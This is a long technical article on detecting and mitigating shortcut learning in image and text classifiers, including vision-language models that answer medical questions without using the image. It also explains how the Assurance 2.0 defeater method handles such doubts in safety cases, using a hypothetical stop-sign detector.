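If a model can still name a disease after someone blacks out the affected organ, its answer probably comes from something else. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tested this on 93,203 chest X-rays and 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. They made five versions of each dataset. One had whole images, one had only the lungs (or only the optic disc, where doctors look for glaucoma), and one had everything except that region. The other two repeated the masking with a rectangle, so that the mask's outline didn't reveal the region's shape. They trained separate networks on each version and tested them on all five.

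When detecting fluid around the lungs, every network scored an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.93 on the kind of image it was trained on, including those trained on images with the lungs masked out. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view scored 0.72, so the masked images contained more information than those three variables. For all five conditions in the study, networks trained on whole images did better on X-rays without lungs than on X-rays showing only the lungs.

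The eye photographs gave the hoped-for result. Networks that saw only the optic disc scored 0.78, while networks that never saw it scored 0.58, or 0.44 with the rectangular mask. The researchers then looked for a cue inside the disc region. Disc size alone doesn't indicate glaucoma, but when they enlarged the visible area in images of one class only, the disc-only networks separated the two classes perfectly, even at the smallest enlargement. Masking could not have exposed this cue because it lies in the region that the test treats as legitimate.

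Masking can also suggest a shortcut where there is none. An X-ray with the lungs masked out may still show signs of disease, such as an enlarged heart or fluid near the edge of the mask, and a network may do badly on isolated lungs partly because it wasn't trained on such images.

Covering the sign leaves a worse gap when testing the road-sign detector. Suppose the detector reports a stop sign only when it finds both the octagon and the white line. It would report nothing when the sign is covered and so pass the test, but it would miss every stop sign without a line. The tester also has to hide the surroundings while leaving the sign visible.

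### Comparing cases that share a cue

*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, by Dawood, Branson and colleagues, examines networks that predict a tumour's molecular features from microscope images, a cheaper method than laboratory testing. According to ecancer, the University of Warwick team analysed more than 8,000 samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer. These molecular features tend to occur together. Mutations in the BRAF gene, for example, often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), a kind of genetic damage, so a network can predict one by detecting the other.

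Suppose 200 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and half of those have a BRAF mutation, compared with only 40 of the other 800. A model that reports a BRAF mutation whenever it detects MSI classifies 860 of the 1,000 tumours correctly and has an AUROC of 0.80. Within either subgroup, however, it gives every tumour the same answer, so its AUROC there is 0.50.

The Warwick team therefore measured performance within subgroups, such as only high-grade breast cancers or only tumours with MSI, and found that it often fell substantially. It also compared the networks with a much simpler predictor, tumour grade alone, which pathologists already record. For some tasks the networks scored just over 80%, while grade alone scored around 75%. Any developer with a table of recorded attributes could make this comparison with little effort.

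Subgroup tests only work for factors that someone has recorded, and they divide the data into ever smaller pieces. Lower accuracy in a subgroup may also mean that its cases are harder to classify, not that the model used the factor that defines the subgroup.

### Editing the input

Changing only the suspected cue in an image gives more direct evidence of a shortcut than comparing different patients. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built an image generator that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray. They added one disease to X-rays with no findings and checked whether diagnostic models also raised their estimates for other diseases.

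All the models relied on such shortcuts. Ark+, a large general X-ray model, relied on them least, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for all the findings tested by 20 to 58 percentile points. In another model, ElixrB, predictions of pneumonia and fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 points.

How much of this counts as error depends on what the edits added to the images. Two radiologists reviewed 800 edited images and judged 93% realistic. For the six diseases that the study kept, the generator added the requested disease in 89% to 99% of cases. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 92% of the images where it added fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of those where it added one of the other diseases, so a model that reported an enlarged heart was often right. The test is more convincing for pairs of diseases that the radiologists did not see together.

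Text is easier to edit precisely. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the whole search for shortcuts in text classifiers:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false.
2. The software keeps patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.
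3. It checks whether the classifier overpredicts that label when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and a different model checks the meaning.
5. If the classifier's probability for the label falls significantly, the software records the pattern as a shortcut.

The search found ten patterns in MultiNLI's sentence pairs, including negation and words shared by both sentences. Edits confirmed nine as shortcuts in the BERT classifier and six in the RoBERTa classifier. One pattern raised the odds of its label tenfold, yet neither classifier relied on it. A strong correlation in a dataset is therefore only a reason to test a model, since two models trained on the same data can rely on different patterns.

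The search finds only patterns that someone could write as a short program, so it misses patterns in topic and style. Edits often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on each pattern's own effect. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the label. Because the sample was small, the true share of edits that did not preserve it could be as high as 11.5% at 95% confidence.

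### Predicting something implausible

A developer can look for shortcuts without a particular cue in mind by training a network to predict something the images should not reveal. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) did this with knee X-rays from a large American study of arthritis. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that their networks predicted with surprising accuracy whether patients abstained from beer or from refried beans. The networks apparently relied on differences between clinics and X-ray machines, and they could also learn the year an X-ray was taken. When the researchers tried to remove such cues, the networks learned others.

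The experiment shows that the images contain cues about the patients that a network can find, but not that a network trained to diagnose arthritis would use them. A failed prediction wouldn't rule out shortcuts either, because a cue could predict arthritis without predicting anything about beer. The test takes little work. A developer could try to predict from cropped pictures of road signs which week the car recorded them or which annotator drew the box. If that works, the next step is to check whether the week or the annotator also predicts the class of sign.

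### Models that answer without looking

General-purpose models that accept both images and text can take a shortcut by relying on a question's text to make predictions about an image. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, 2023) tested four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro 1.0, on 1,014 medical cases. Their accuracy rose steadily as the accompanying text became more informative, and fell sharply when the text hinted at a wrong diagnosis. Informative text did not improve human performance on the same kind of task.

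Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested frontier models on visual benchmarks with the images removed. On every benchmark, every model kept more than half of the accuracy it had with the images. On multiple-choice questions, guessing accounts for part of that.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that, for 46.1% of questions in ten subject areas, at least one of five commercial models could answer correctly without the image. That figure includes lucky guesses, since one success among the five models was enough. The image improved accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points, depending on the subject area. The paper traces the problem to training. Ignoring the image raises the lowest loss a model can reach by exactly the amount of information the image adds to the question. When most questions can be answered from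 their text alone, that increase is close to zero.

Removing the image shows what a model can do without it, but not whether the model uses an image when it has one. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues tested this by swapping X-rays. They asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions. They repeated each question about whether a disease was present twice, each time with another patient's X-ray. The correct answer stayed the same for the first replacement X-ray and reversed for the second. An ideal system would keep all its correct answers after the first swap and change all of them after the second.

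| System | Accuracy on all questions | Correct answers changed, same right answer | Correct answers changed, opposite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (receives no image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |

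LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, answered yes to every question. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the right answer stayed the same as when it reversed. The text-only model beat both and scored 91.8% on 452 questions in which the disease was always present. Even the three systems that did use the image repeated about half of their correct answers after those answers had become wrong. Their stated confidence was no higher when a correct answer depended on the region that radiologists had marked than when it did not.

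The swap test can prove that a system ignores the image, but a system that passes may still rely on the wrong part of it, because a swap replaces the whole X-ray, including any cues in it. For example, if sicker patients more often lie down for their X-rays, a system that detects their position will seem to respond to the disease. When Lotfinia and colleagues kept only the questions for which all three X-rays had the same view, the gap between the two kinds of swap narrowed but remained clearly positive.

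### Four ways to retrain

A developer who has found a shortcut can rebalance the data or change how the model learns from them.

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* needs a label for the cue on every training image. Each group starts with an equal weight. At every step, the software measures the average loss in each group, multiplies the group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with that loss, rescales the weights to add up to one, and updates the network on the weighted loss. With two groups and a growth rate of 0.01, the setting that Alavi used, if one group had a steady loss of 2.0 and the other 0.1, the first would have 87% of the weight after 100 steps. The method has little effect once the network has memorised the rare images, because every group's loss is then close to zero.

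*Last-layer retraining* assumes that an ordinary network has already learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. The developer trains the network as usual, freezes every layer except the last, and fits a new last layer to a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. This takes little computing time, and only the small dataset needs cue labels. The cat and dog experiment showed that the method can do little for a network that never learned the core feature.

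*Generative classifiers* need no information about the cue. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the input, while a generative one learns how probable the input is given each label, then applies Bayes' rule to choose a label. For images, the software adds random noise to the picture and has a diffusion model predict that noise, once for each possible label. It repeats this with several noise samples and picks the label with the smallest average error. For text, it puts a marker for each label in front of the passage in turn and picks the label whose marker makes the passage most probable. This takes at least one run of the model per label, so a camera system with 43 sign classes would need far more computing per image than an ordinary classifier.

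*Training on label-preserving edits* requires a person or software to identify the cue, but not to label it in each image. The developer changes the cue at random, for example by replacing backgrounds, and checks that each edit leaves the core feature intact. The network then trains on the edited images, usually with a penalty for answering differently before and after an edit.

Retraining on edited images can improve a model but also introduce a new shortcut. Cooke and colleagues retrained an X-ray model on real and edited images, and its AUROC on new images from the original source rose by 0.04 to 0.14, depending on the disease. On Spanish X-rays it rose by 0.01 to 0.11 for five diseases and fell slightly for lung masses. But each edit had added only one disease, and the retrained model tended to underestimate a disease when another was present.

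### How well the methods work

Alavi compared several methods using the same pretrained network. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Spawrious is a set of generated dog pictures in which the setting predicts the breed. The other benchmarks appeared in earlier sections.

| Method | What it needs to know about the cue | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | Blond hair | Spawrious, simpler links | Spawrious, mixed links |
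|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| ShortcutProbe | Nothing | 85.6% | 88.5% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 32.7% |
| Just Train Twice | Labels on validation images | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% | 53.7% | 26.6% |
| Group robust optimisation | Labels on training and validation images | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | Labels on validation images | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 71.9% | 44.1% |
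| Exact edits | Its name and a way to edit it | 94.0% | 94.1% | – | – | – |
| Generated edits | Nothing | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 73.2% | 46.5% |

Just Train Twice gives extra weight to images that a first model got wrong. ShortcutProbe looks for shortcuts as directions in the network's internal representation, without naming them. It did very well on three benchmarks but made no difference or did slightly worse on the other two. No method is best on every benchmark, and a developer with a new dataset cannot tell in advance which benchmark it will resemble.

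This comparison does not include generative classifiers. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch and used no information about the cue, even to choose settings, so their scores below are not comparable with those above.

| Test | Ordinary | Just Train Twice | Last-layer retraining, balanced by class only | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
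| Waterbirds, worst group | 32.2% | 32.9% | 31.6% | 79.4% |
| Blond hair, worst group | 50.5% | 42.1% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Cancer in tissue, new hospital | 78.3% | 65.8% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images, worst region in later years | 27.5% | 31.8% | 26.1% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 53.3% | 55.6% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

Without cue labels, last-layer retraining did not improve results on the bird dataset, and Just Train Twice made the cancer detector worse. The generative models had the highest score in every row, but two of those scores were barely above the next-best method's. On toxic comments, the generative model's average accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for ordinary training. A worst-group accuracy of 79.4% still means about one error in five for that group.

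Software can sometimes supply the missing labels. Ravuru and Srivastava ran their confirmed patterns over a collection of online comments and used the results as group labels for last-layer retraining. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% earlier researchers had reached with handmade labels. Images are harder to label automatically. Delzer and Bender tried a tool that groups images by which pixels influenced the network, but it worked poorly with complex features and very small groups. In their experiments with eight images per rare group, the most consistent remedy was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which generates images that would change the model's answer and adds them to the training data. It was also the only method they tested that needed no group labels.

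### Exact and generated edits

The last two rows of Alavi's table come from a procedure called PEEL, for Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn. It starts with a list of candidate edits, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark, and applies each one to images that the model has not trained on. A validator discards edits that seem to have changed the label. PEEL then measures how far each type of edit moves the model's score, compared with edits that should not matter, such as a slight crop. If a type moves the score significantly more, an audit checks a sample of its results. Edited images of the types that pass go into the training data, the model is retrained, and the cycle repeats until no remaining edit has an effect.

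Measuring the score matters because a model's final answer may not reveal that it relies on a cue. Alavi added eight redundant cues to the cat and dog pictures. Changing one cue rarely changed the answer because the other seven outweighed it, so a test that counted changed answers found none of the cues in three of five runs. The test based on scores found all eight. When Alavi edited only four of the cues, accuracy fell by 42 points on images where the other four pointed to the wrong answer. Li and colleagues had seen the same effect in UrbanCars.

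PEEL's results also depend on which harmless edits it uses for comparison. One version proposes its own candidate shortcuts by having a language model describe how images that the model being tested gets wrong differ from those it gets confidently right. When this version used slight crops and colour changes as the comparison, it wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 edits that should have had no effect, such as replacing one lake with another. Comparing each edit with a harmless edit of the same kind removed these false alarms, but Alavi introduced this fix only after seeing the problem.

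Alavi planted an edit that pasted in a bird of the other class but kept the old label. The audit found all 50 sampled examples to be bad and rejected that type of edit. Without the audit, worst-group accuracy on the birds with watermarks fell from 98.2% to 85.6%.

These results rely on exact edits, which are possible because the benchmark images are built from separate layers. With ordinary photographs, a developer has to generate the edits. The automatic version identified the background in Waterbirds, both cues in UrbanCars and gender in the blond-hair task using only the model's mistakes. It then scored 93.5% on Waterbirds and 94.1% on UrbanCars when it could choose from the benchmarks' own exact edits, but 80.0% and 72.0% with generated edits.

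So the software had found the right cue, but the editor usually failed to change it. The generated edits damaged the object in at most 0.3% of cases, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. A validator that checks only whether the label still holds will accept an edit that changes nothing. On the blond-hair task, where gender is not a separate layer of the image that can be removed, the method gave 42.8% and ordinary training gave 44.8%.

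The BSI road-sign images are real photographs, so a developer who wanted to remove white lines from them would be in the weaker position. Editing out a line on tarmac is probably easier than changing a person's gender in an image, but someone would have to check both that the line was gone and that the sign remained.

### A certificate with numbers

PEEL ends with a certificate, an upper limit on the model's error rate on edited images. If an edit preserves the label, the model can be wrong on the edited image only if it was wrong on the original or the edit changed its answer. The error rate on edited images is therefore at most the original error rate plus the rate at which edits change the model's answer.

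Both rates come from samples, and some accepted edits are bad. In the worst case, none of the bad edits changed an answer, so all the changes fell on the good ones. With e as the observed error rate, c as the highest rate of changed answers for any edit type, and b as an upper limit on the share of bad edits, the certificate is

error after edits ≤ e + s₁ + (c + s₂)/(1 − b).

The terms s₁ and s₂ allow for sampling error. At 95% confidence, with k edit types and n samples per estimate, s₁ = √(ln(60)/2n) and s₂ = √(ln(60k)/2n).

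Suppose that the road-sign developer observes an error rate of 1% and tests five types of edit with 10,000 samples for each estimate. The most disruptive type changes 2% of answers, and at most 3% of edits are bad. Then s₁ is 1.43% and s₂ is 1.69%, and the limit is

1% + 1.43% + (2% + 1.69%)/0.97 = 6.2%.

Hawkins's requirement allows the detector to miss a stop sign in at most 5% of frames. This certificate is too weak to meet it, even though the observed figures alone add up to only about 3%. To bring the limit below 5%, the developer would need about 27,000 samples for each estimate. To justify the 3% figure, an auditor would also have to check at least 188 edits of each type and find no bad ones.

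Much of the excess comes from the formula for s₁ and s₂, which allows for the most variable data possible. The exact binomial calculation that Alavi uses for the audit is also valid for these rates and would give a limit of about 3.7% from the same 10,000 samples. The developer could then claim to meet the 5% limit for the edits tested. In Alavi's experiments, the certificate always held but was loose. For the birds with watermarks, it gave limits of 7.8% to 8.9%, although the measured error was below 2%.

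The certificate's omissions are more serious than its looseness. It covers only cues that someone has edited. If the five edit types change backgrounds, posts, shadows, glare and road colour, it places no limit on errors caused by a missing white line. It also covers only images with one edit each, though the edits can differ between images. A detector might still work when either the line or the junction behind it is missing but fail when both are, as the networks trained on UrbanCars did.

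It also does not cover roads where a cue is consistently reversed. An edit that sets the line to present or absent at random leaves it unchanged in about half the images, so if 2% of answers change overall, 4% may change in images where the line switched. Generated edits dilute the figure further. If only 14% of them altered the background, and answers changed only in those images, a 2% change rate overall would be a rate of about 14% among images with a new background.

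The certificate also assumes that the validator accepts edits regardless of what the image shows. A validator that tended to reject difficult images would make the model look safer than it is. In Alavi's extreme example, the validator accepts edits only of images that the model already gets wrong, and the edits never change the answer. The model is then wrong on every edited image, but the formula still gives a limit close to its ordinary error rate. The developer also needs new data for the certificate, because data used to choose the edits or train the model would make the result too favourable.

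### Why the data cannot identify the core

Shortcuts are much harder to find because software cannot, in general, work out from the training data which features will remain reliable. This limit follows from Alavi's result that two features can exchange the roles of core and cue. On images where the features disagree, a classifier's accuracy with one feature as the core and its accuracy with the other as the core add up to 100%, so at least one must be 50% or lower. More data from the same source or a better algorithm would not help.

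The same limit applies to generative classifiers and ShortcutProbe. They succeed when their built-in biases happen to favour the right feature, for instance because the core feature matches the label more consistently than the cue does. If the cue were more consistent, the same bias could favour the shortcut. Data from a second source can help, but as DeGrave and colleagues pointed out, only if the cue's link with the label differs there.

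Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments include an example of the same problem. In MultiNLI, the word "never" is a spurious cue that nearly triples the odds that one sentence contradicts the other. In film reviews, certain words of praise or criticism raise the odds of a label about fivefold, but they are part of what makes the label right. Judged by the statistics alone, the words in the reviews would look like the worse shortcut. When the software replaced those words but kept each reviewer's opinion, the classifier's answers hardly changed, so the software recorded no shortcut. Those edits required a language model that could judge whether a review still expressed the same opinion, which takes knowledge about reviews that the word counts do not contain.

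## How can a safety case answer these objections?

Once someone suspects a particular cue or set of wrong labels, a reviewer can record the doubt in the safety case as a defeater, which the developer then has to address openly.

The most developed method for this is Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, proposed for critical systems in general. They set a demanding standard, indefeasibility. The developer must have searched for doubts so thoroughly that everyone can be confident no remaining doubt would change the decision. Applied to a machine learning component, the method comes down to five steps:

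1. A reviewer writes down the doubt and attaches it to the claim, evidence or reasoning step that it threatens.
2. The developer turns the doubt into a counter-claim that a test could show to be false.
3. The team chooses the test and fixes the pass threshold before running it.
4. The team judges whether the result answers the doubt, reduces it or sustains it.
5. The team states what remains unproved, and someone with the authority to do so accepts it or refuses.

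Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) give the rules for their software in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*. Under these rules, an unexamined doubt immediately makes the item it points to unsupported, along with every claim above it. One open question about the test images therefore also leaves the claim that the car is safe unsupported.

If the evidence shows that the counter-claim is false, the team has refuted the defeater and can keep it as a comment for later reviewers who have the same worry. If the counter-claim is true, the developer must change the system or the argument, or accept the flaw as a residual risk if it is insignificant. Many counter-claims are only partly true, for instance when a weakness exists only in heavy rain. The developer can then replace the original defeater with a narrower one, which they must also answer or explicitly accept.

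The third step matters most for shortcuts, because many tests would give the same result whether or not the model relied on the cue. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure of the weight of evidence, from I. J. Good, is the logarithm of the ratio between those two probabilities.

Suppose a detector that uses the sign itself has a 95% chance of passing the ordinary test. A detector that relies on the pole has the same chance, because the test images also contain poles. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a pass provides no evidence about whether the detector relies on the pole. On photographs of stop signs without poles, the first detector might have a 90% chance of passing and the second a 1% chance. A pass would then favour the first detector by 90 to 1. These probabilities are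 invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer "low", "medium" and "high" to numbers. But even a rough comparison would show a developer that the ordinary test score does not answer the objection.

### Claim points and defeater cards

Assurance 2.0 gives rules for handling a doubt, but a reviewer also needs to know where to look for one. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, an earlier paper by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, proposed assurance claim points, which are markers on the links in a safety argument. A marked link can connect a claim to the narrower claims below it, to its evidence, or to its context, such as a list of hazards. For each marked link, the developer must supply a separate argument that gives grounds for trusting the link, identifies gaps in the developer's knowledge and explains why the remaining gaps are acceptable.

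*Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues) adapts this to machine learning. Its pattern has six claim points, which cover the safety requirements, the operating environment, the model, the development data, the test data and the verification results. Separate points for development and test data are useful because the same wrong label can teach the model a bad rule if it is in the development data and hide a failure if it is in the test data.

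Hawkins and colleagues also advise checking whether separate lines of argument share a gap. In the road-sign case, the ordinary test score and the proof about haze have the same weakness if every image used for both contains a white line, even though they look like independent evidence.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that developers document defeaters inconsistently, which makes later audits difficult. Its card is a one-page form that records the doubt, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the developer responded. The form also has fields for hidden assumptions, the limits of the remedy, the remaining risk, and a status such as open, mitigated or residual.

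One of their examples is a drone that combines radar, a camera and radio signals to avoid other aircraft. Its safety argument depended on the assumption that three sources were more reliable than one. According to the card, combining them amplified shared errors when individual sensors were badly calibrated, and the remedy, which keeps the camera from pointing too near the sun, is not available on every airframe.

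The same card shows why a reviewer should read the numbers closely. It counts delays of more than 1.5 seconds in two of eight test flights as breaches of a two-second limit, although a 1.6-second delay would be within that limit. Gohar and colleagues describe two case studies and have published twelve more cards, but they have not yet tested whether the cards help reviewers find more problems.

### Three defeaters for the road-sign detector

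The faults in this table are hypothetical. Each approach to a stop sign counts as a single test, and the sign counts as missed if the detector finds it in fewer than half of the frames from that approach.

| Doubt | Counter-claim | Test | Pass threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector relies on the pole or the junction instead of the sign | It misses more than 5% of stop signs that lack a pole, a junction or both | Film 80 real stop signs in each of those three situations | No missed signs |
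| The detector relies on artefacts of synthetic rain | The artefacts cause false reports of stop signs, or detection is at least 5 points worse in real rain than in synthetic rain | Add synthetic rain to 600 images of other signs, and compare 300 stop signs in real heavy rain with 300 in synthetic | No false stop signs, and a 95% upper limit on the gap below 5 points |
| Labels of half-hidden stop signs are wrong | More than 2% of the visible half-hidden stop signs in the verification data lack a correct label | Search whole images without seeing the labels, then compare | No errors among 186 signs |

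**The pole and the junction.** The test needs all three situations because the networks trained on UrbanCars did far worse when both cues misled than when only one did. If the detector missed 5% of signs in one situation, it would have a 1.7% chance of detecting all 80 test signs there. The chance of wrongly passing the detector in at least one of the three situations is therefore at most 5%.

This threshold is hard to meet, because a good detector that missed only 1% of signs would detect all 240 just 9% of the time. A sensible team would therefore plan a larger test and decide in advance how many misses to allow. The team could usefully add photographs of junctions that have a bare pole and no stop sign but, like covering up the sign, this would not expose a detector that needs both cues.

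If the detector fails, the developer can retrain it with more images of signs in unusual places. The next test needs new signs, because the old ones have influenced the model. The developer should also repeat its tests for other cues, since removing one shortcut can strengthen another.

Passing the test would still leave gaps in the evidence. Many stop signs without poles stand on temporary frames at roadworks, where the detector might be recognising them by the traffic cones. The test would also provide little evidence about whether the detector relies on white lines if most of the chosen sites had one. A 5% miss rate is tolerable only while signs without poles are rare. If they make up 2% of the signs on a route, the limit allows one additional miss per 1,000 signs, but that figure would rise if councils began mounting more signs without poles.

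Adding the generator's synthetic rain streaks to pictures of other signs tests whether the streaks make the model report a stop sign. If the model reports no stop signs in 600 of these images, the developer can be 95% confident that the false-report rate is below 0.5%. A detector could still pass if it uses the streaks only to settle doubtful cases where a real stop sign is present, so the test also needs images with real rain.

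If the detector finds 98% of 300 signs in synthetic rain and 97% of 300 signs in real rain, the upper limit on the gap is about 3.1 points, which passes. If it finds only 94% in real rain, the observed gap is 4 points and the upper limit is about 6.6, which fails. The two sets should match in distance, light and strength of rain. The detector must also meet its normal requirement in real rain, because otherwise it could pass by doing equally badly in both.

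Even then, 300 signs filmed during two storms are a small sample of the weather. The result would not cover water on the lens, spray from lorries or rain at night unless the team had filmed those conditions. It would also no longer apply if the developer retrained the detector with images from a new generator.

**Half-hidden signs.** The 2% threshold comes from the safety requirement, which limits the miss rate to 5% across all frames. Applying that limit to half-hidden signs alone is stricter than the requirement. If the detector misses 3% of correctly labelled half-hidden signs, the worst case is that it also misses every one whose label is absent or wrong. If 2% of half-hidden signs have absent or wrong labels, the true miss rate would then be 0.98 × 3% + 2%, or 4.94%, just inside the limit. If the measured miss rate were 4.5% instead of 3%, only about 0.5% of the labels could be absent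 or wrong.

The developer would need an audit that found no errors in 149 signs if the auditors noticed every wrong label, or in 186 signs if they noticed 80% of them. A clean result would still not cover signs so well hidden that both the original annotators and the auditors missed them, and the detector is likely to miss those too. It would also not cover the training labels, which need a separate audit.

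### Designing the label audit

If an audit checks about 300 random labels and finds no errors, it bounds the error rate of the whole dataset at about 1%, but it can miss a much higher error rate in a rare condition. Suppose that 260 of 52,000 labels belong to half-hidden signs in fog at night. A random sample of 300 would contain 1.5 of them on average and has a 22% chance of containing none, so the audit could find no errors even if all 260 were wrong.

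The auditor should therefore sample each safety-relevant condition separately. In a group of only 260 labels, the auditor would have to check 164 and find no errors to be 95% confident that at most two are wrong, so the team might as well check all 260.

Some of the recorded tags used to group images are wrong. The audit therefore also needs some images drawn without regard to their tags. For these, the auditors record the conditions from scratch and search the whole scene for unlabelled objects.

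Auditors also make mistakes. If they notice only 80% of wrong labels, finding no errors in 300 labels shows only that the true error rate is below about 1.25%. To restore the 1% bound, they would have to check 373 labels and find no errors. The team also needs evidence for the 80% figure, which it can get by planting known errors among the labels the auditors check. If they find 48 of 60 planted errors, the observed detection rate is 80%, but the lower 95% limit is only about 70%. At that lower rate, the 1% bound requires a sample of about 427 labels.

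A second auditor is likely to miss many of the same errors as the first, such as a mislabelled sign that is dim and distant. Two people who each catch 80% of errors would together catch 96% if their mistakes were unrelated, but they will catch fewer if they tend to miss the same ones. The planted errors should resemble the difficult ones, since an auditor who notices a large stop sign labelled as a speed limit may not notice a missing box for a sign behind a branch.

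Software can find suspicious labels with much less effort, but its results are a poor basis for estimating the error rate. Penquitt and colleagues used two trained detectors to test three methods that compare the recorded boxes for pedestrians in KITTI with a detector's own boxes. The researchers had independently identified 330 missing or badly placed boxes for reasonably clear pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall. One detector's boxes covered at most 260 of these and the other's at most 186, so the second missed at least 44%. Without the size limit, up to 66% went undetected.

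The main cause was the detectors, because a method that ranks a detector's boxes cannot flag a pedestrian the detector did not box. A developer who audits labels with a model similar to the one under test will therefore tend to miss the errors that inflate that model's score. The tools are still worth running, because they found hundreds of errors in less time than people need to draw the boxes. But when they flag no more errors, some of the remaining labels may still be wrong.

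Correcting labels can also make them worse. In the quickest process that Penquitt and colleagues tried, 11 people answered only whether a box contained a pedestrian, which took about 38 seconds per box. This process introduced several hundred new errors, and the researchers conclude that low-quality relabelling adds more errors than it removes. Their full process, which sought more answers when people disagreed, took about 125 seconds per box. In a check of 200 images, its labels still missed about 0.5% of pedestrians, and about 0.8% of the boxes were duplicates.

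A team that corrects its labels should audit them again with a new random sample. It should also rescore the model, because a miss rate calculated against the old labels no longer applies to the dataset in the safety case.

### Safeguards outside the model

A developer who cannot refute a defeater can sometimes make it matter less. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that, besides gathering more evidence, the developer could change the design, for instance by adding a backup, or limit the conditions in which people use the system.

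**A narrower operating domain** helps with known problems that the car can recognise. If the rain defeater remains open, the manufacturer can forbid automatic driving in heavy rain. The safety case then needs evidence that the car can detect heavy rain. If its rain sensor does so 90% of the time, a tenth of the exposure remains. Restricting use does not help with an unknown cue, because the manufacturer cannot limit driving to places where the cue is present without knowing what the cue is. Even for a known cue such as the white line, the car would need to reliably detect a missing line before reaching the junction.

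**An independent sensor** can help a great deal, but only if its failures are independent of the first sensor's. Suppose that 2% of stop signs have no white line. Two cameras run separately trained detectors, and each detector misses all of those signs and, independently, 1% of the rest. Each detector then misses 2.98% of signs. Multiplying the two rates suggests that both detectors miss the same sign 0.089% of the time, or about one sign in 1,100. But both miss every sign without a line, so the true rate is about 2.01%, or one in 50, which is about 23 times higher.

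Two channels with different brands of camera can still fail together if both models learned from roads with the same markings. A stored map of stop signs is a better backup because it uses no visual cues. The map can still fail at the same place as a camera model, though for a different reason, because a junction with newly laid tarmac and no white line may also have a new stop sign that is not yet on the map. The developer should therefore measure how often both channels fail together at sites where the suspected cause is present, instead of inferring this from their separate failure rates.

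**Monitoring in use** can take place in the car, where a monitor detects a dangerous condition and blocks its effects. Bloomfield and colleagues list this as one response when a defeater reveals a flaw in the system. The manufacturer can also monitor the whole fleet for failures and update the safety case. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, a counterpart to *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, proposes operational claim points, which connect arguments about operation to the design-time claims they affect. A report of a missed sign can then be traced to the claim it contradicts.

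A detector's own log doesn't record the stop signs it misses. Finding them requires another source, such as a map or a record of a human driver braking where the detector reported nothing. A car with no driver can't supply the braking record.

Monitoring also begins after the public has been exposed. If 1,000 cars each pass 20 stop signs a day and miss one sign in 1,000, they will miss about 20 on the first day. Fleet monitoring could reveal the problem quickly, but it would not have prevented those misses. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers of general-purpose AI who rely on monitoring to catch unforeseen failures can seldom be sure the monitor would recognise those failures, and the same difficulty applies here.

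A record of operation without failure is weaker evidence than it may seem. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if all we know about a system is that it has run for a given number of hours without failure, it has only about a 50% chance of running for the same number again without failure. If engineers were already 95% confident that the system had no critical faults, they could expect about ten times as many further hours without failure. For conventional systems, that prior confidence comes from a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Developers do not understand neural networks that well, so they cannot simply assume the same factor of ten.

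### Should confidence be a number?

Once a team has dealt with its defeaters, managers want to know how confident they should be in the whole safety case. Barrett and colleagues try to express that confidence as a probability, but their own example shows how unstable the result can be. They gave seven parts of an argument confidences between 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying these gives an overall confidence of 0.17. A more cautious method adds up the doubts and gives a negative number, which they round up to zero.

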